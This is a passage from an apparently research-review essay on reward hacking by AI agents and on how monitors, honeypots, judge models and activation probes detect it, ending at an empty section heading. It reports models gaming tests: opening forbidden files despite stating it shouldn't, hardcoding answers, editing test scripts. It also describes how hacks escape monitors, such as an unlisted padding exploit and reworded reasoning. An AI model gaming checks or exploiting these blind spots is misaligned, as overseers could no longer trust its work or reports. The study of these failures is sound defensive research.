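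*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents in ten categories of work. In one, an agent must work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken. The photograph's metadata points to a file that contains the reference coordinates. An agent may notice the pointer without penalty, but trying to read the file counts as cheating. Nine categories work roughly like this, and the tenth measures how far a model shifts its estimates towards the user's opinion. The overall score, the plain average of the ten, ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7.

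One of their records shows that an agent can state an intention and then act against it. Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein, and a checker had rejected seven of its designs. The model then found a file of a colleague's designs. It wrote that it shouldn't look at them, because passing them off as its own would misrepresent its abilities, but it opened the file in the next step.

The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI risks that December, with reward hacking as one of its 17 benchmarks. It put the reward hacking rates of the best models, including Opus 5.5, between 0.7% and 9.5%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, based on reporting by TechCrunch, gives Opus 5.5's rate as 4.1% across 25 scenarios. Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself and controls what it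 reports from them.

### One model, two rates

Three models appear in both sets of results under the same name and version number.

| Model | CheatBench, Phan and colleagues | Tracker, as iAfrica reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

Opus 5.5's rate is far below the other two on both tests, which is decent evidence of a real difference. Which of the other two is worse depends on the test. There is no single right number for Opus 5.5, because its rate depends heavily on what the evaluators chose to put in the test.

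Opus 5.5 scored 62% in CheatBench's mathematical research category, 20% in biology, 10% in each of three other categories and 0% in the remaining five. Mathematics therefore contributed more than half of the model's 11.2% average. Without it, the average would have been 5.6%, close to the tracker's figure.

More generally, let $r_k$ be the rate at which a model hacks in situations of kind $k$, and let $w_k$ be the share of situations of that kind. The overall rate is

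$$r=\sum_k w_k\,r_k.$$

CheatBench weights its ten categories equally, but no company's work divides up that way. Suppose a company uses Opus 5.5 half for mathematical research and half for reports to clients, and every task comes with a shortcut like the planted ones. The expected rate is 0.5 × 62% + 0.5 × 0%, or 31%. For a company that uses it for reports and software repairs, the expected rate is 0%. Such shortcuts are less common in real work, and some will be of kinds for which nobody has measured $r_k$.

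The number of scenarios also affects the score. If the tracker weights its 25 scenarios equally, a model that always hacks in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, the same as a model that hacks 4% of the time in every scenario. A developer whose product resembles that one scenario would want to know which kind of model it was buying.

Evaluators also differ on what counts as a hack. In CheatBench's mathematics tasks, an agent cheats if it reads even the first few lines of a planted proof, even if it then rejects the proof or tells the user about it. Gray Swan describes reward hacking as getting a favourable outcome without completing the intended task, which suggests a narrower definition, though the description is only one sentence long. Studies of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, differ too. Stein, Brown and colleagues found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%.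 The later *Every Model Cheats* (2026) also counts failed attempts, as well as web searches whose wording shows that the agent was looking for the answer.

Small changes in an agent's instructions can greatly change how often it cheats. Phan and colleagues reran another group's chess test, in which an agent could secretly consult a chess program. The original instructions referred to beating the best chess algorithms, which no agent could do by its own play. Phan and colleagues changed one sentence to refer instead to playing ability against other players. The cheating rate fell from 90% to 15% for GPT-6 Astra and from 30% to zero for Claude Fable 5.1. Each rate is based on twenty games.

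On CheatBench, adding the instruction "Don't cheat!" cut GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate from 47.4% to 2.8%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 74.9% to 58.9%. The software that connects a model to its tools also matters. Excluding the category about users' opinions, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases with Meta's own software and 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative. Anyone who quotes a model's hacking rate should therefore say which tasks, instructions and software it comes from.

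### The hacks that nobody recognised

A hack gets onto Krakovna's list only if someone sees the behaviour, realises that it isn't what the designer wanted and reports it. The list would have 50 entries if 100 hacks occurred and people recognised and reported half of them, but also if 5,000 occurred and people reported 1%, so we can't distinguish these cases from the list alone.

METR has some direct evidence that the share of hacks missed can be large. On one set of tasks, its staff first looked for hacks in runs with unusually high scores. In the three task families where they found some, they checked every run by hand and found far more. Many of the attempts had failed and so hadn't raised the score. High scores were no help on another set of tasks, many of which were scored only pass or fail, so METR had another model read the records. Both the score search and the model also flagged many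 harmless runs, which someone had to check.

A successful hack can be even harder to find if its result looks ordinary. Anyone watching a boat go round in circles can see that something is wrong, but a made-up summary in the correct format looks real until someone searches for the article it supposedly summarizes. The catalogue therefore probably contains too many conspicuous hacks and too few ordinary-looking ones, and a detector trained on it would learn to recognize the conspicuous kind.

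Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have missed, and in principle it also works for hacks. Suppose one search of a set of records finds 40 hacks, a second finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second search found half of the first search's 40 hacks, so if the searches are independent, it probably found about half of all the hacks. Since it found 30, the estimated total is 60. The two searches together found 50, which leaves about 10 that neither found. But two searches for hacks are rarely independent. If well-disguised hacks are hard for both to find, the true number is higher than 60, and if neither search can detect a certain kind of hack, the estimate leaves that kind out.

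Honeypots avoid part of this problem because the evaluator knows about every planted opportunity and can record each time an agent takes one. But evaluators can only plant shortcuts they have thought of, and their ideas come partly from hacks they have already seen. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that his team first noticed the cheating while testing agents on freelance jobs. An agent might, for example, use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. Phan and colleagues write that an agent's low score on their benchmark shows "only that it did not take the opportunities we planned". The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a similar caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

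An agent might also behave better because it suspects a test. In CheatBench, however, agents that voiced this suspicion cheated more often than the rest, in 74.6% of cases against 62.3%. This suggests that suspicion didn't lower the benchmark's cheating rate, but the comparison can't account for suspicions that agents didn't voice.

The list is still useful, because one confirmed case refutes a claim that a certain kind of failure can't happen. Cases from rule-writing programs, games, hospitals and chatbots over more than forty years are also good evidence that the next measure will have loopholes, and that some of them will surprise the people who designed it. This is a good reason to want a detector, but no one can use the list to estimate what share of future hacks a given detector would catch.

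The list offers even less evidence about environment shift. Krakovna includes only cases in which a system games its objective. The save_note agent wouldn't qualify, because it still does exactly what it did when the company approved it. People would also be less likely to report it, since there is no strange behaviour or suspicious score to notice. Updates that break a safety proxy could therefore be very common even though the list has few entries.

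## Why most detectors catch only hacks defined in advance

People who look for reward hacking mostly run extra tests, watch certain files, plant honeypots or ask a judge model to read a record of the agent's work. Most of these methods require someone to describe hacking before the search begins. A file check needs the exact names of the files, while a judge model can work from a one-sentence description. How well a detector catches unfamiliar failures depends on how far it can generalize beyond the description it was given.

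### Held-out tests and file checks

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) made hacking easy for coding agents and compared several ways of detecting it. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a public collection of programming-contest problems. For each problem, the agent works in a folder that holds the problem statement, a solution template, some test cases and a script that runs the tests. It can edit all of these files, so it can hack by writing the expected answers into its program (hardcoding), having the program read them from the test-case file, or changing the tests.

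Gabor and colleagues hold back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent, and run them once the agent has finished. A program full of memorised answers should pass the visible tests and fail at least one held-out test. The method's big advantage is that nobody has to describe how an agent might cheat. But it assumes that cheating leaves the program wrong, that the held-out tests will expose the error, and that the agent cheats well enough to pass the visible tests.

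Each of these assumptions failed at least once. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI all attempted every problem, and on the 145 problems with sound tests they hacked five times in total. Claude Code hardcoded some of the answers to three problems, and at least two of those programs failed even the visible tests. Gemini CLI edited the test script and removed its time limit, then submitted a correct program that passed every test. Claude Code also wrote three programs that passed all the visible and held-out tests with shortcuts that don't solve the problems in general. Gabor and colleagues call these heuristic solutions and count them as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking.

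The other nine problems had faulty tests, such as tests that accept only one of several correct answers. Agents hacked in 9 of 27 attempts at these problems. Across all 154 problems, agents hacked 14 times, and the held-out tests flagged seven of those hacks. Of the other seven, four passed every test and three failed the visible tests. The held-out tests also flagged three heuristic solutions and four honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

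A simpler method, the file check, raises an alarm if the agent edits or deletes the test cases or the test script. It caught the Gemini CLI edit that the held-out tests missed. It also raised an alarm at least five times when Gemini CLI deleted the script after passing the tests, probably because the agent had been trained to clean up after itself. It can't detect hacks that don't change either file, such as hardcoding. The check works as well as it does because Gabor and colleagues knew which files an honest agent has no reason to touch. The fixed list of outside tools in the save_note example is the same kind of check, accurate only for the tools on the list.

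### Honeypots

In a honeypot, the designer chooses the hack as well as the check. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, describe this formally. They surround an ordinary environment with a layer of software through which every action of the agent must pass. The designer writes a list of hacks, $\mathcal{H}$. Each hack $h$ on the list is a function of what the agent has just observed and the action $a$ that it takes next:

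$$h(\text{obs},a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the action triggers the hack}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A run counts as hacked if any function on the list returns 1 at any step. Nobody has to read the record afterwards, so the check takes little effort and gives the same answer every time.

They applied this to text games. In Wordle, they hid the answer in a file and counted opening the file as a hack. In the Tower of Hanoi, a planted bug let the player put a larger disk on a smaller one, which the rules forbid. In two-player games, an agent could read its opponent's instructions or add text to what the opponent saw. Across twelve models, the average hacking rate was 12.7% for hidden solutions and 34.8% for planted bugs. A model's rate for one kind of hack was a poor predictor of its rate for another. GPT-5.4 mini never opened a hidden solution but exploited a planted bug in 40% of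 runs, while GLM-5.1 opened hidden solutions in 10% of runs and its opponent's instructions in 60%.

A honeypot alarm proves that the agent took the action, but not why. Roth and colleagues accept that an agent may open a file out of curiosity and that a weak player may trigger the bug by accident.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 realistic tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. They added an "admin" folder with the reference solution and the tests, plus a note explaining what the files are for. Monitoring software records every attempt to read or write these files. They call the result "sound but not complete". Every flag corresponds to a real access, but an agent that fools the checker without accessing the folder counts as honest, so the measured hacking rates are lower bounds.

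They also ran four of their models on other benchmarks, and the hacking rates differed widely. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and an agent can pass only by cheating, all four models hacked at least 78% of the tasks. On the problems from Gabor and colleagues, none hacked more than 2%. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on the tasks with the admin folder and least often on ImpossibleBench. A model's low rate on one list of hacks is therefore weak evidence of how often it uses hacks that aren't on the list.

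Knowing about a vulnerability in advance also helps prevent hacks. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of tasks without a warning, in 15.9% when the instructions mentioned an unspecified vulnerability, and in none when they told it to avoid solution and test files. Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked more with the vague warning (59.8%) than without it (47.7%). Roth and colleagues regard the vague warning as the realistic case because designers usually don't know which vulnerabilities they have left open.

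### Judge models and the cases used to test them

A judge model needs much less preparation. Gabor and colleagues gave their judges the problem, the agent's final program and a short list of ways to cheat, such as reading the test files or hardcoding outputs. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes and GPT-5 raised one false alarm, but the comparison included only 12 hacks, too few to say with confidence which judge was best. GPT-5 also missed two hacks on the problems with faulty tests. Both involved an incorrect test case, and because the judges didn't see the tests, code written to satisfy that case may have looked like an honest mistake.

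Contest programs are short, and Gabor and colleagues expect judges to find larger projects harder. Two datasets contain longer records of agents at work.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, a benchmark of 517 records of software work with about 26 messages each. Of these, 268 contain at least one hack from a list of 54 types. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the records using the list, and three software engineers checked them. The models tested as judges did not see the list. GPT-5.2 did best, with an F1 score of 45% when it read one record at a time and 63% when it could compare several. (F1 falls with both missed hacks and false alarms.) The judges had more trouble with hacks that depend on what the code means in context than with those visible in its form. They were leading models in January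 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

METR (2025) released the other dataset, MALT, which has 10,919 records from 21 models. METR had already begun using judges on its own evaluations and wanted to know whether the judges worked. The best judge reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking, and the best judges caught 80% to 90% of bad runs at a false positive rate of 5%.

In these figures, "90% caught" means 90% of the hacks that people had some way of finding. Only 103 records show a model hacking without being asked to misbehave. METR found them by following up odd scores, searching for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and having a model sort the records. People then reviewed every hack. A hack with an ordinary score and no such words could easily have escaped all of these searches, and overlooking it would not lower a judge's score. METR warns that its natural examples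 are few and not very diverse, and considers a strong result on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks.

### The same judges on six datasets

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) put eleven public datasets into a common format and tested six judge models on 5,021 cases from six of the datasets, including MALT and TRACE. They added CheatBench too late to use it in the experiments. The judges had no special training. They were given a few examples and a definition of reward hacking as optimising a proxy in ways that don't fit the intended task, then asked to estimate the probability that a user would want a warning.

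Qwen 3.5 Flash performed best, with an AUROC of 0.962 and a false positive rate of 3.5%. GPT-5 Nano performed worst, with an AUROC of 0.817, and flagged 35.3% of the harmless cases. These AUROCs pool all the datasets, which can inflate a judge's score because many of the pairs compare a hack from one dataset with a harmless case from another, and the two may be easy to tell apart for reasons unrelated to hacking. When the AUROC is computed within each dataset and then averaged, Qwen's falls to 0.943, which is still high.

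Long records of tool use are a bigger problem. Among the judges that scored all six datasets, the four strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, which contain these long records, than on the other four. Qwen's accuracy fell the most, from 96.1% to 80.2%. The share of hacks that these judges caught fell by about 25 to 28 points, so most of the loss came from hacks they missed. Long records of tool use also look the most like a deployed agent's work.

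It isn't clear what makes MALT and TRACE hard. They differ from the other datasets in length, tasks, mix of hacks and how people checked the labels, and Quan and colleagues don't claim to have separated these causes. GPT-5 Nano, however, was 9.4 points more accurate on these two than on the others.

Accuracy also varied with the kind of hack. The four strongest judges were right in 98% to 100% of cases of reward tampering, in which an agent rewrites the code that computes its reward. They did worst on environment exploitation, such as changing a time limit so that a slow program passes, with accuracies from 54% to 72%. This category has at most 43 cases, so each case changes a judge's accuracy by more than two percentage points. It is also the category closest to environment shift, because in both, the state of the surrounding system determines whether passing a check means anything. In environment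 exploitation, though, the agent makes the change itself, so the record usually contains the command it used.

### Training on some hacks to catch others

A developer with labelled hacks might train a detector on them and hope that it also recognises other kinds. Quan and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-4B, a small model. They trained it on five of the six datasets to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a case was reward hacking, then tested it on the remaining one. They repeated this, leaving out each dataset once.

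| Dataset left out | Cases | AUROC before training | AUROC after training on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | 334 | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Jozdien's realistic reward hacks | 1,605 | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| Matonski's prompts | 100 | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| MALT | 419 | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| TRACE | 517 | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 2,046 | 0.869 | 0.729 |
| Average | | 0.859 | 0.895 |

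The average rose by 0.036, and five of the six datasets improved. But without Jozdien's dataset, a collection of hacks on coding problems and literary questions, the average would have fallen slightly.

The result for School of Reward Hacks was in the opposite direction, and the difference was large. The dataset consists of short tasks whose instructions name a flawed measure, and some of its hacks involve only style or length. A detector trained mainly on other kinds of cheating may not flag a long-winded answer. The small training set may also explain the result. School of Reward Hacks is the largest dataset, so leaving it out left only 2,354 cases for training, the fewest in any of the six runs. Quan and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning on the same cases, and the AUROC on School of Reward Hacks rose by 0.018, which was not statistically significant.

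A better ranking also didn't always mean better probabilities. After training, the model gave some wrong answers with much higher confidence. On TRACE, the AUROC rose a little, but accuracy at the usual threshold fell slightly, from 57.6% to 56.7%. Someone who kept an alarm threshold set before training would have gained nothing there.

Transfer between formats was even worse. The collection contains multiple-choice questions, where one answer is the hack, as well as ordinary written answers and records of work. Training on written answers raised the AUROC on other written answers from 0.783 to 0.997 but lowered it on multiple-choice questions from 0.587 to 0.445. Training on multiple-choice questions raised the AUROC on others of that type to 0.999 but lowered it on written answers to 0.492. Both low results are about chance or slightly worse. The two formats also contain somewhat different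 behaviour (flattery of the user occurs only in the multiple-choice part), so format may not be the only cause. Still, a developer who saw only the 0.999 would not have known that the detector was useless on written answers.

A software update is arguably a larger change than any in these experiments. All six datasets in the table contain agents that cheat in some way, yet experience with five of them did not reliably help with the sixth.

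### An exploit that no rule or prompt named

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested monitors on an exploit that nobody had described to them. The agent has to check a list of customer orders against delivery records. Its visible score is the share of listed orders it has marked complete. It can cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence of delivery. The monitor's instructions mention both of these known exploits.

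In 60 runs, a small agent attempted the known exploits 14 times. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most capable monitor in the study, caught 6 to 11 of the 14, depending on its instructions and how much evidence it received. It also flagged 1 to 3 of the 35 runs in which the agent had honestly failed. A simple program with one rule for each exploit caught all 14 and flagged one honest failure. A rule that costs almost nothing to run can therefore beat a language model when people know exactly what a hack looks like.

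The unfamiliar exploit was padding. Suppose the agent has to handle four orders and completes two, for a score of 50%. It then adds two orders from another batch to its list and completes those as well. Now four of the six orders on the list are complete and the score is 67%, although the required work hasn't moved. Kezendirane scripted five such runs, and Gemini flagged none of them. In a repeat with 25 new runs, it again flagged none. (The 95% interval for that result runs from 0% to 13%.)

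Gemini's explanations usually described the extra orders correctly but then classified the run as unfinished work. One version of the instructions defined manipulation as any action that raises the visible score without corresponding real progress, which fits padding exactly. Gemini still didn't infer that finishing extra orders would raise the percentage.

A much smaller monitor, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged all 25 padded runs and none of 25 honest runs with the same number of unfinished orders. But all 25 of its explanations were wrong. They described the agent as removing required orders from the list, when it had added some. The model seems to have reacted to any change in the list. When Kezendirane gave it more evidence about each step, it also flagged 15 of the 25 honest runs. It might still be useful as a crude alarm, but its explanations would lead a reviewer to look for the wrong thing.

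The study covers one artificial task and one scripted form of padding. Gemini ran with minimal reasoning, so a stronger model with more time to think might do better. Kezendirane suggests asking the monitor to recompute the score without the suspicious action, using information already in the record, but has not tried it.

### Detection with and without the agent's reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, and reading it makes hacks easier for a judge to detect. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps. They collected 331 command-line tasks that an agent can pass by cheating, with 3,632 records of hacks and 2,352 of legitimate solutions. They prepared three versions of each hack and had GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious each version was.

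| What the judge read | AUROC | Hacks caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, tool calls and results | 0.97 | 82% |
| The same, with mentions of hacking edited out of the reasoning | 0.95 | 62% |
| Tool calls and results only | 0.92 | 44% |

The AUROC falls only a little from the first row to the last, while the share of hacks caught falls by almost half. This can happen because the AUROC averages over every possible threshold, while an alarm with few false positives catches only the hacks that score above nearly all harmless runs. Without the reasoning, many hacks no longer score that high.

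*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) reports that a tiny trained detector matched the AUROC of a leading judge model at roughly a ten-thousandth of the cost per record. When trained on actions alone, the detector reached an AUROC of only 0.76. Rewording the reasoning let 23% of hacks escape detection, and the data came from just three agent models.

On MALT, by contrast, METR found that access to the reasoning made little difference for detecting reward hacking. METR suspects this is because an attempted hack normally shows up in the agent's code or other output. Quan and colleagues found that the effect of the reasoning depends on the judge. Removing it lowered the AUROC of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950 on a sample of 800 cases, but raised the AUROC of the small Qwen3.5-4B from 0.779 to 0.849 on a larger set.

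Bercovich and colleagues may have found a large effect because they asked the agents to look for ways around the checker. An agent asked to do this will probably discuss it openly. Training monitors on requested hacks may also prepare them poorly for hacks that arise without a request. Kezendirane cites work by Li and colleagues in which monitors trained on requested hacks often failed on hacks that emerged during reinforcement learning.

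For environment shift, access to the agent's reasoning may not help. The save_note agent has no information about the update, so nothing prompts it to write different reasoning afterward.

### False alarms when hacks are rare

Most of the test sets described here contain roughly as many hacks as harmless cases, but in ordinary use hacks may be far less common. If 100 of 10,000 runs are hacks, a judge that catches 82% of hacks with a false positive rate of 5%, as in the first row of the table above, raises 82 true alarms. It also raises 495 false alarms, 5% of the 9,900 harmless runs. Only 82 of the 577 alarms, or about 14%, are true.

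In general, if $p$ is the share of runs that are hacks, $d$ the share of hacks that the detector catches and $f$ its false positive rate, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are true}=\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}.$$

The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on $p$. If half of the runs were hacks, the same judge would raise 4,100 true alarms and 250 false ones, so 94% of its alarms would be true. If only 1% were hacks and the judge couldn't read the agent's reasoning, it would catch 44 hacks and raise 495 false alarms, so 8% of its alarms would be true. With 1% hacks and 82% detection, the judge's false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8% for half of its alarms to be true.

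Figures from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which Gabor and colleagues quote, are close to this example. METR found 18 hacks in 789 runs (2.3%). Its judge missed 16.7% of hacks and flagged 4.6% of harmless runs. If those rates apply to the same runs, the judge correctly flagged about 15 runs and wrongly flagged about 35.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. A person who reads the 577 flagged runs finds 82 of the 100 hacks and skips more than 94% of the records, which is worthwhile for an evaluation team. If each alarm instead blocked the agent's action, the alarms would interrupt harmless work 495 times. In either case, 18 hacks raise no alarm.

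### How much a general judge recognises untaught

The same results can be read more hopefully, as evidence that strong general judges already recognise many hacks that nobody trained them to find. Quan and colleagues gave their judges a short prompt and no labelled cases. The best judge still ranked a random hack above a random harmless case 96% of the time, on hacks ranging from padding an answer with superlatives to rewriting a checker so that it always passes. Deshpande and colleagues kept their 54 types of hack secret, and the judges still found many of the hacks. A list of file names could not do that. Judges will probably also improve as models do. Gabor and colleagues' weakest judge was GPT-3.5, the oldest model they tried.

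This is a fair point, and it makes a general judge the best of these detectors for hacks that nobody has listed. However, the hacks in these datasets may not have been new to the judge. Language models learn from public text that includes many accounts of reward hacking and perhaps some of the datasets themselves. The prompt also mentions tampering with tests, exploiting tools and deceiving or flattering evaluators, which covers much of what the datasets contain. Padding an order list is a fairer test because no instruction mentioned it, and there the capable monitor flagged 0 of 30 runs. But a result from one inexpensive model on one exploit isn't conclusive, and a study with stronger judges and a dozen newly invented exploits would be much more informative.

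Better judges would help less with environment shift, because the save_note calls look the same before and after the update. To catch the leak, a judge would need evidence of what save_note now does, and someone would have to collect it outside the agent's record.

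## Detectors that look for signs of hacking without naming the hack

Some detectors look for a trait that hacks are supposed to share, such as unusual actions or surprisingly little reasoning, so they don't need a description of the particular hack. They can detect an unfamiliar hack only if it has that trait.

### Comparing an agent with a trusted one

The anomaly test that Pan and colleagues proposed in 2022 is an early example. They had built nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulations: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing and an Atari game. With five of the nine, the true reward fell as the policies became more capable. In four of those cases, the fall was sudden and hard to predict from the earlier trend.

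A developer who can't observe the true reward would miss such a fall. Pan and colleagues therefore gave their detectors a trusted policy, which people had checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. The detector runs an unknown policy and stops at regular steps. At each one, it compares the probability $p_a$ that the trusted policy would take action $a$ with the probability $q_a$ that the unknown policy would. One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance, which they define as

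$$H=\frac12\sum_a\left(\sqrt{p_a}-\sqrt{q_a}\right)^2.$$

The distance is 0 if the two policies behave identically and 1 if they never choose the same action. For example, it is 0.4 if the trusted policy brakes with probability 0.1, the unknown one brakes with probability 0.9, and both otherwise drive on. The detector then scores each run by either the mean of its distances or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

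No detector was given examples of hacks, so every hack in the test was new to it. Each detector in the main comparison had an AUROC below 0.6 on at least one of the five tasks. On the COVID task, the range had an AUROC of 0.88 and the mean just under 0.6. On a traffic task where the proxy measured speed only near the merge, the mean had 0.75 and the range 0.57. The samples were also very small. The COVID task had 13 policies, 6 of them problematic, so an AUROC of 0.88 means that the detector correctly ranked 37 of the 42 pairs of one problematic and one other policy.

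The method assumes that departures from the trusted policy are suspicious. But a better policy also departs from it, and a harmful policy may depart only slightly at each step.

### Changing the input to see whether the score survives

A hack often raises a score through features that shouldn't matter. If removing the bold headings from an answer lowers its score from 8 out of 10 to 6 although the facts are the same, two of its points came from formatting. Akter, Shihab and Sharma turn this idea into a detector in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. Given a piece of behaviour and the evaluator that scores it, the detector makes controlled changes and audits them for validity. It then classifies a better score as reflecting either better content or an exploitable feature, such as formatting or a bug in a physics simulation.

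The method doesn't require a description of a particular hack, but someone has to be able to say which features shouldn't matter. It would probably miss a hack that uses a feature nobody thought to vary.

The stress test appears in the paper's January 2026 revision and in the published version. The July 2025 original had a different title, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, and described six separate detectors. Both the original and the published version report that 78.4% of flagged episodes were hacks and that the method flagged 81.7% of all hacks, based on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes. The figures are weak evidence for the stress test in particular, because they are identical even though the methods described differ. At least two of the original six detectors also need the true objective as an input, which developers seldom have.

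### Measuring how much reasoning a reward takes

A model that has found a leaked answer doesn't need to solve the problem. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, use this to detect hacks that the model's written reasoning doesn't mention. (They call their method TRACE, but it has nothing to do with the benchmark of that name by Deshpande and colleagues.)

The test takes a problem and the reasoning that the model wrote for it. It cuts the reasoning short, makes the model answer at once and records the average reward. Repeating this with different cuts gives a curve $f(x)$, the average reward when the model has only the first share $x$ of its reasoning. The score is the area under the curve,

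$$\int_0^1 f(x)\,dx.$$

In an invented example, an honest model might earn 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.275. A model that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.8 with no reasoning and 1 from the 25% mark onward, for an area of 0.975. The test flags an answer if its area is higher than the average for the same model before reinforcement learning. This assumes the model wasn't hacking then.

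Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted loopholes in maths and coding problems and trained models on them. In one maths setting, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number. To label the hacks, they swapped the leaked answer for a wrong one or checked the model's answer again without the loophole.

When maths answers were leaked, the test reached an F1 score of almost 1 on a model with 3 billion parameters. A judge model 24 times as large, which read the full reasoning, reached about 0.7. When coding solutions were leaked, the test scored about 0.6, while a somewhat smaller judge stayed below 0.1.

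The test also helped to find a loophole without a description of it. About a quarter of the training problems contained leaked answers. The researchers sorted the model's responses into two groups by score, without using labels. They asked a language model how the groups differed, and it identified the problem numbers. Grouping the responses by the judge's verdicts did not reveal the loophole. This result is promising, but the researchers had planted the loophole themselves, and real ones may be subtler.

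The method assumes that hacking takes less reasoning than the task does. If a model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, it may need little reasoning even when it isn't using a loophole. In one coding setting, the smallest model stopped writing any reasoning, so there was nothing to cut. Some hacks also take a lot of effort, as the agents' break-in at Hugging Face must have. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect models to mention complicated hacks more often in their reasoning, where a judge can see them. In line with this, their largest judge did better when using the leaked answer required some calculation.

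### Reading a model's internal activations

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A developer with access to the model can read the activations as it writes.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a monitor that uses internal activations to detect reward hacking in three small models, from the Falcon, Llama and Qwen families. They trained one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on School of Reward Hacks, a collection of short tasks with flawed measures. A sparse autoencoder describes each token's activations as a combination of a few features, and a simple classifier uses these features to estimate the probability that the token came from the hacking version. The monitor averages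 these probabilities over tokens and layers, and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

Wilhelm and colleagues then tested the monitor on models it had not been trained on, whose own training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward hacks. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on the finished answers. But the hacks in these mixtures came from the same collection as before, so this tests the monitor on new versions of a model, not on new kinds of hack. Also, the monitor's training labels recorded only which version of the model wrote each response, so it may partly recognise the effects of a particular training set.

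Activations may also contain signs of hacking before it becomes frequent. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems with exploitable tests. At intervals, they showed a model a finished solution and asked whether it was correct, whether the tests would accept it and how it might pass without being correct. Judge models rated the answers. The ratings rose before hacking became frequent, and high ratings predicted later hacking even when the current rate of hacking was low. They also found directions in the activations that corresponded to these abilities, and removing them reduced hacking. A high rating is only a warning, because a model that understands the tests well can also use this knowledge to write correct code.

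### Attempted and successful hacks

Anyone who trains a monitor on examples has to decide what counts as a hack, including whether a failed attempt does. Suppose an agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing its code. The hack works only if the other tests pass, but the agent has made the same attempt either way.

*HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels attempted and successful hacks separately in 173,561 records of a small model, Qwen3-8B, writing programs. A record counts as an attempt if the final files contain tampered tests, hard-coded outputs, special treatment of the visible test inputs or some other way around the evaluation. An attempt counts as a success if it passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones.

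On problems where the agent could edit the tests, activation monitors trained on successes had AUROCs between 0.13 and 0.65 for detecting attempts (chance is 0.5), compared with 0.96 to 0.998 for monitors trained on attempts. This is probably because only 294 of the 11,003 attempts in this part of the training data succeeded, so training on successes meant labelling more than 10,000 attempts as harmless. When the agent couldn't edit the tests, most attempts succeeded, and the choice of label made much less difference.

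HackTrace's main activation monitor scores each token using activations from two layers, then averages the eight highest scores, so a few suspicious lines can raise the result even in a long program. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.987 on finished work and 0.917 halfway through the agent's last turn. Adding simple features of the finished files raised the AUROC on finished work to 0.997.

The monitors were tested on new problems, but they had seen the same kinds of hack in training. The original instructions had also encouraged hacking. They told the agent to pass the tests by any means necessary and, when it couldn't edit the tests, explicitly allowed it to print the expected outputs. When the agent was given neutral instructions and couldn't edit the tests, it hacked in only 37 of 4,000 runs. Without further training, the monitors caught 70% to 87% of these hacks and flagged 0.1% to 0.4%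 of the honest runs. One version flagged about 32 hacks and 12 honest runs, so nearly three quarters of its alarms were correct even though hacks were rare. This is impressive, but all 37 hacks were hard-coded outputs or special treatment of test inputs, which the monitors had already learned to recognise.

### When the detector becomes part of the reward

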